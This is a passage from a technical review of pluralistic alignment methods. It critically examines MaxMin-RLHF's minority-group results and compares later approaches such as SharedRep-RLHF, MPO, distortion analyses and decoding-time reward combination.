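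Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on data from the two groups that disagreed about difficulty, varying each group's share. As the ratio of majority to minority data went from 1:1 to 2:1, 6:1 and 10:1, the model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 0.704 to 0.488, 0.452 and 0.42. For the majority, it rose from 0.668 to between 0.716 and 0.728. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.004, which suggests 250 test comparisons per group and a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The minority's 28-point drop is far too large to be due to chance. Most of it occurs between 1:1 and 2:1, so accuracy can fall sharply even for a group that supplies a third of the data.

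Even so, the two groups must often have picked the same answer. If they had disagreed on every pair, one reward model could not have predicted both groups' choices about 70% of the time at the 1:1 ratio.

After four rounds, the expectation-maximization step had put every user in the correct group. The setup made this easier than it would be with real people, who differ from one another within any group. There were exactly two groups, the algorithm was set to look for two, and all users in a group had the same instruction.

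For the final comparison, GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates in percent. In the skewed mixes, the minority is the group that wants expert, detailed or unfriendly answers. The last two columns give averages over the three pairs.

| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Detailed | Friendly | Unfriendly | Majority average | Minority average |
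| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| One reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| One reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| One reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 45.4 |

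At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, GPT-4 judged the model trained with ordinary RLHF to be worse than the untrained model for all three minority groups. With max-min training, both the majority and the minority had win rates above 50% in every pair, and the majority's results were not visibly worse than with ordinary RLHF.

The skewed rows are the wrong baseline for the method, though, because the max-min model seems to have learned from balanced data. Chakraborty and colleagues write that the original users were "evenly distributed in two clusters" before they ran expectation-maximization. The 10:1 model had far fewer examples of minority preferences, so the comparison mixes the benefit of the max-min rule with the benefit of better data. A fair test on a skewed population would train both methods on the same skewed data, as the GPT-2 experiment did.

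Max-min scores higher than the 1:1 model in all six columns, but by an average of only 4.3 points for the groups on the minority side and 1.4 for the others. A win rate based on 50 judgments has a standard error of about 7 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error is about 10 points for the difference between two win rates and about 6 for the average of three such differences. The 4.3-point lead is smaller than this last figure, while the 11.8-point lead over the 10:1 model is about twice as large. These estimates are rough, because using the same prompts for every model may make the comparisons more precise, and because the effective number of judgments is unclear (a figure such as 57.78% cannot come from 50 judgments counted once each). GPT-4 was also both the source of the preferences and the judge, so the experiments would not reveal any way in which it misrepresents real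 users.

The preprint's abstract claims an average gain in win rate of more than 16% over conventional RLHF, and more than 33% for minorities. The abstract in the ICML proceedings gives neither figure. The 33% matches a single comparison, expert answers at 10:1, where the win rate rises from 45.1% to 60.0%, a gain of 15 percentage points, or 33% in relative terms. The 16% is harder to trace. The relative gain in the two groups' average win rate exceeds 16% only for the simple-against-expert pair at 10:1, where it is 17%. Over all three pairs, the relative gain is 13% against the 10:1 models and 5% against the 1:1 models.

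## Tests, criticisms and alternatives, 2024 to 2026

Max-min training does not work well when the minority is much smaller than the 20% used in the GPT-2 test. Mukherjee and colleagues, who call max-min the "de-facto framework" for fairness between groups, repeated the test with minority shares as low as 1%. The minority's scores fell well short of those from a policy trained on the true rewards.

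### Learning a small group's reward

Max-min training fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons, and the model's error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has roughly ten times the error of one fitted to all 10,000. Training for the worst-off group then means optimizing for an unreliable reward.

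SharedRep-RLHF reduces the number of weights it must learn from each group's own data. A reward model typically computes its score from the last layer of a frozen language model, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. A separate reward model for each group needs a weight for each of these numbers. SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's comparisons to learn a few common features that condense the numbers, and learns only a few weights per group. Mukherjee and colleagues used two features for movie reviews and 16 for math problems.

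In the new review task, the majority wants short reviews, while the minority gives positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In the math task, both groups give correct answers a weight of 20%. Beyond that, the majority wants brevity and the minority wants a Socratic style that uses guiding questions. The table shows the percentage of the trained policy's answers that score higher for the minority than those of a max-min policy trained on the true rewards.

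| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, max-min | Math, SharedRep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 21.4 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 25.2 | 26.0 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 31.8 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

The advertised gain of "up to 20%" comes from the math task with a 5% minority. In that run, the majority's win rate fell from 30.4% to 9.5%. With minorities of 15% and 20%, max-min did better on math. It also did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, despite having less data. Some of the gaps therefore probably reflect chance differences between training runs. On the third task, dialogue with a model of about one billion parameters, SharedRep-RLHF gained only one or two points.

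The evidence supports sharing features when a group is very small, but Mukherjee and colleagues' guarantee is too strong. They state that the error of every group's reward model shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This cannot hold in general, because a group's weights still have to come from its own comparisons. A group with a single comparison would get inaccurate weights however much data the other groups supplied. Mukherjee and colleagues miss this because they treat the errors of all groups as one common error in their proof.

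### Max-min as a weighted average

However much data each group supplies, max-min remains a form of weighted averaging. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, work out the weights.

The lowest of several rewards is also their lowest weighted average, since one can put all the weight on the worst-off group. Max-min therefore amounts to a game in which the policy tries to raise the weighted average and an opponent picks the weights that lower it. With the KL penalty included, the objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so a minimax theorem allows the two steps to change places:

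max over policies of (min over weights) = min over weights of (max over policies).

On the right-hand side, the weights come first. For any fixed weights, finding the policy is ordinary RLHF with a single reward. The least favorable weights are those for which even the best policy achieves the lowest value. The closed-form solution then gives

max-min policy(y) = product over groups u of [best policy for u(y)]^weight(u) / Z.

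In the earlier example, A has rewards of 1 and 0 for the two groups, B has 0 and 1, and C has 0.7 for both. By symmetry, the least favorable weights are equal. If beta is 0.1 and the three answers start out equally likely, each group's own best policy gives C 5% of the time. Their weighted product gives C 79% of the time, because each group's policy almost rules out the other group's favorite.

Wang and colleagues use the formula to avoid a further round of reinforcement learning. They train one policy per reward, estimate the weights from samples and combine the policies. With models of three and seven billion parameters, they report results comparable to or better than those of max-min training, while using much less computation for training. Generating an answer takes more computation, however, because every policy has to run.

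A developer could thus reach the max-min policy with a single reward, but needs the groups' separate rewards to find the right weights. Copying the minority's comparisons several times into a pooled dataset is not quite the same, because it averages the groups' choice probabilities, whereas the formula averages their rewards.

### Fixing the level of each group's rewards

The least favorable weights depend on the level of each group's rewards, so adding 1 to all of the second group's rewards switches the max-min answer from C to A. With beta at 0.1, all the weight moves to the first group, and the trained policy becomes that group's best policy, which gives A 95% of the time. The second group's average reward, measured on its original scale, falls from 0.66 to 0.03.

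Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that choices determine each group's rewards only up to a constant. They reply that assuming rewards are linear in the features makes groups comparable, but this only moves the arbitrary choice of constant into the features. Adding the same vector to the features of every answer leaves the differences between answers unchanged, and therefore the predicted choices too, but it shifts each group's rewards by a different amount.

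The same problem undermines their formula for the number of comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group. The formula relies on a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose best policy spreads probability most evenly over the answers. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's best policy, so the lemma does not hold for rewards in general. In the dialogue test, they infer from the majority's negative average score that the majority is worse off than the minority. If the reward models that produced these scores were trained on comparisons, as is usual, their zero points are arbitrary, so the negative average does not support that inference.

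*MPO* contains a better answer. Wang and colleagues warn that if one reward is lower than the others for every answer, max-min will largely follow that reward and ignore the rest. They therefore replace each reward by

normalized r(y) = r(y) − beta × log(average of exp(r / beta) under the starting model).

A constant added to r also appears in the second term, so it cancels. In the example, the policy goes back to giving C 79% of the time, whatever constant one adds to either group's rewards.

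This normalization also changes which group the rule favors. The subtracted term is the highest value, including the KL penalty, that the group could reach with its own policy. A group's normalized value is therefore the negative of its alignment gap, and *MPO*'s version of max-min minimizes the largest alignment gap. It favors the group that loses most by sharing a policy, which need not be the group with the lowest reward.

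Wang and colleagues cite work that uses a different normalization, subtracting each group's lowest reward. This also removes the shift, but it makes the choice depend on answers that nobody wants. Suppose a fourth answer, D, has a reward of −10 for the first group and 0 for the second. After subtraction, the first group's rewards for A, B and C are 11, 10 and 10.7, so the second group now looks worse off whichever of the three the policy gives. Adding D therefore makes max-min pick B, the second group's favorite, even though the policy will never give D.

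### Welfare and the limits of comparisons

People's choices between answers also don't show how much they benefit from each one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the resulting loss as "distortion", which is the average benefit under the best possible policy divided by that under the policy learned from comparisons, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, only half the benefit that the best policy would give them.

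The analysis represents each user's benefit from an answer as a number between 0 and 1 and uses kappa times that benefit as the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. Kappa measures how consistently people choose the answer that is better for them. At a kappa of 4, a user who gets a benefit of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B picks A 98% of the time.

A case built on their construction shows that pooled comparisons can hide which answer has the highest average benefit. Suppose kappa is 4 and, for 17% of users, answer A has a benefit of 1 and every other answer has 0. For the remaining 83%, A has a benefit of 0 and every other answer has 0.1. The first group nearly always picks A, while the second chooses the other answer 60% of the time. In the pooled data, A and every other answer each win half their comparisons. A's average benefit is 0.17, twice the 0.083 of the others, but collecting more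 pooled data would not reveal the difference.

The best guarantee belongs to Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states the sense in which it is the best: no rule that sees only anonymous comparisons has a lower worst-case distortion, apart from lower-order terms. The limit is

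kappa / 2 × (exp(kappa) + 1) / (exp(kappa) − 1),

which is about 1.08 for a kappa of 1 and 2.07 for a kappa of 4. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, because near-certain choices show which answer someone prefers but hardly anything about how much.

Gölz and colleagues found that when the policy had to stay near the starting model, ordinary RLHF's distortion was exponentially worse than that of Nash learning. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) traced this exponential gap to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model writes. If both come from the same distribution and the developers clip the learned rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to kappa, which is optimal up to a constant factor. The usual procedure, in which people compare the starting model's own answers, comes close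 to this favorable case, but reusing comparisons of another model's answers does not.

The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually fail just because users differ. That conclusion defends RLHF on average welfare, whereas MaxMin-RLHF objects that a policy can be nearly optimal on average and still give a small group almost no benefit.

The result changes if it is known which users belong together. In the 17% case, separate reward models would give a reward difference of 4 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. Weighted by group size, these differences correctly favor A. This supports the first half of MaxMin-RLHF, which is to use separate reward models, as long as everyone has the same kappa. If the larger group split 60/40 out of carelessness, the models would underestimate how much it stands to lose.

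The same case counts against the second half, the max-min rule. If each group's lowest reward is set to zero and the KL penalty is left out, max-min gives A only 9% of the time, because the larger group can gain at most 0.1 and the rule raises the smaller group no higher than that. Minimizing the largest alignment gap gives A 91% of the time and raises the average benefit from 0.09 to 0.16.

### Different answers for different groups

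A chatbot with user accounts can give different users different policies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) proposed a way to do this for groups that developers name in advance and that may overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. Each group has its own distribution over answers. A user gets a weighted mixture of the distributions for all their groups, and the user's one comparison updates each of those distributions. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single distribution for that group.

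Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated the comparisons. Distortion for the worst-served of six groups (lower is better) averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning that used one policy for everyone. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12. The single policy therefore raised average welfare but left the worst-served group worse off than random serving did. The simulated minorities in MaxMin-RLHF had fared the same way, but here the ratings came from real people.

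In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers. Both tests involve a few fixed answers to a single question, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a model that writes its own answers. If a group's share of the users halves, the method also needs about twice as many users in total to serve that group equally well.

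Brodkey and colleagues did not test max-min training, but they criticize a related method that minimizes the largest training loss of any group, because a group whose loss is below the maximum may still be far from its own best result. Max-min training has the same weakness, since a group's result does not affect the objective while another group is worse off.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several rules for combining groups' preferences, treating countries in the Pew Research Center's global surveys as groups that do not share their data. They favor an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly, and it often had the most even scores. But when they trained on one of their ranking scores, using the minimum reward did not help the worst-served country,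 which scored 0.44, compared with 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.47 under plain averaging.

### Combining rewards at decoding time

Transfer Q Star and Collab, later work from the MaxMin-RLHF team, use decoding-time alignment, which can adapt a model to different preferences without retraining it. Transfer Q Star uses an already aligned model to estimate how a partial answer will turn out, and Collab switches between several aligned models from token to token.

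*GenARM* (2025), by Xu, Sehwag, Koppel and colleagues, including Huang, lets users set the weights among several rewards. An ordinary reward model scores finished answers, which is little help in choosing the next token. *GenARM* instead trains a reward model that assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the reward of an answer is the sum of their logarithms. With two such reward models, the system picks the next token according to

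log base model(token) + w1 × log reward model 1(token) + w2 × log reward model 2(token).

A user can get more caution and less detail in the next answer by changing w1 and w2. Xu and colleagues report that the method beats earlier decoding-time methods and matches methods that retrain the model. They also report that a small reward model can steer a much larger language model. The formula resembles *MPO*'s product of policies, but the weights come from the user rather than from a search for the worst-off group. The method also avoids the problem of reward levels, because adding the same constant to the scores of all possible next tokens doesn't change their probabilities.

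*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), by Chehade, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, including Manocha and Bedi, replaces weights with minimum standards. It borrows the idea of satisficing from research on human decisions, where people often pursue one main goal and only require the others to be good enough. The method maximizes one reward while keeping the others above thresholds. During generation, it converts the thresholds into weights, giving a secondary reward weight only if the answers would otherwise fall below its threshold. In a test that maximized helpfulness subject to a threshold on harmlessness, it beat the best earlier multi-reward decoding method by 22.3% in helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4.

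A company that wants a helpful model with a firm limit on harm can justify a threshold more easily than a weight. But thresholds depend on the level of the reward. If a harmlessness score comes from comparisons, a threshold of 0.5 has no meaning until someone checks which answers pass it, and a new reward model that predicts the same choices may need a different threshold.
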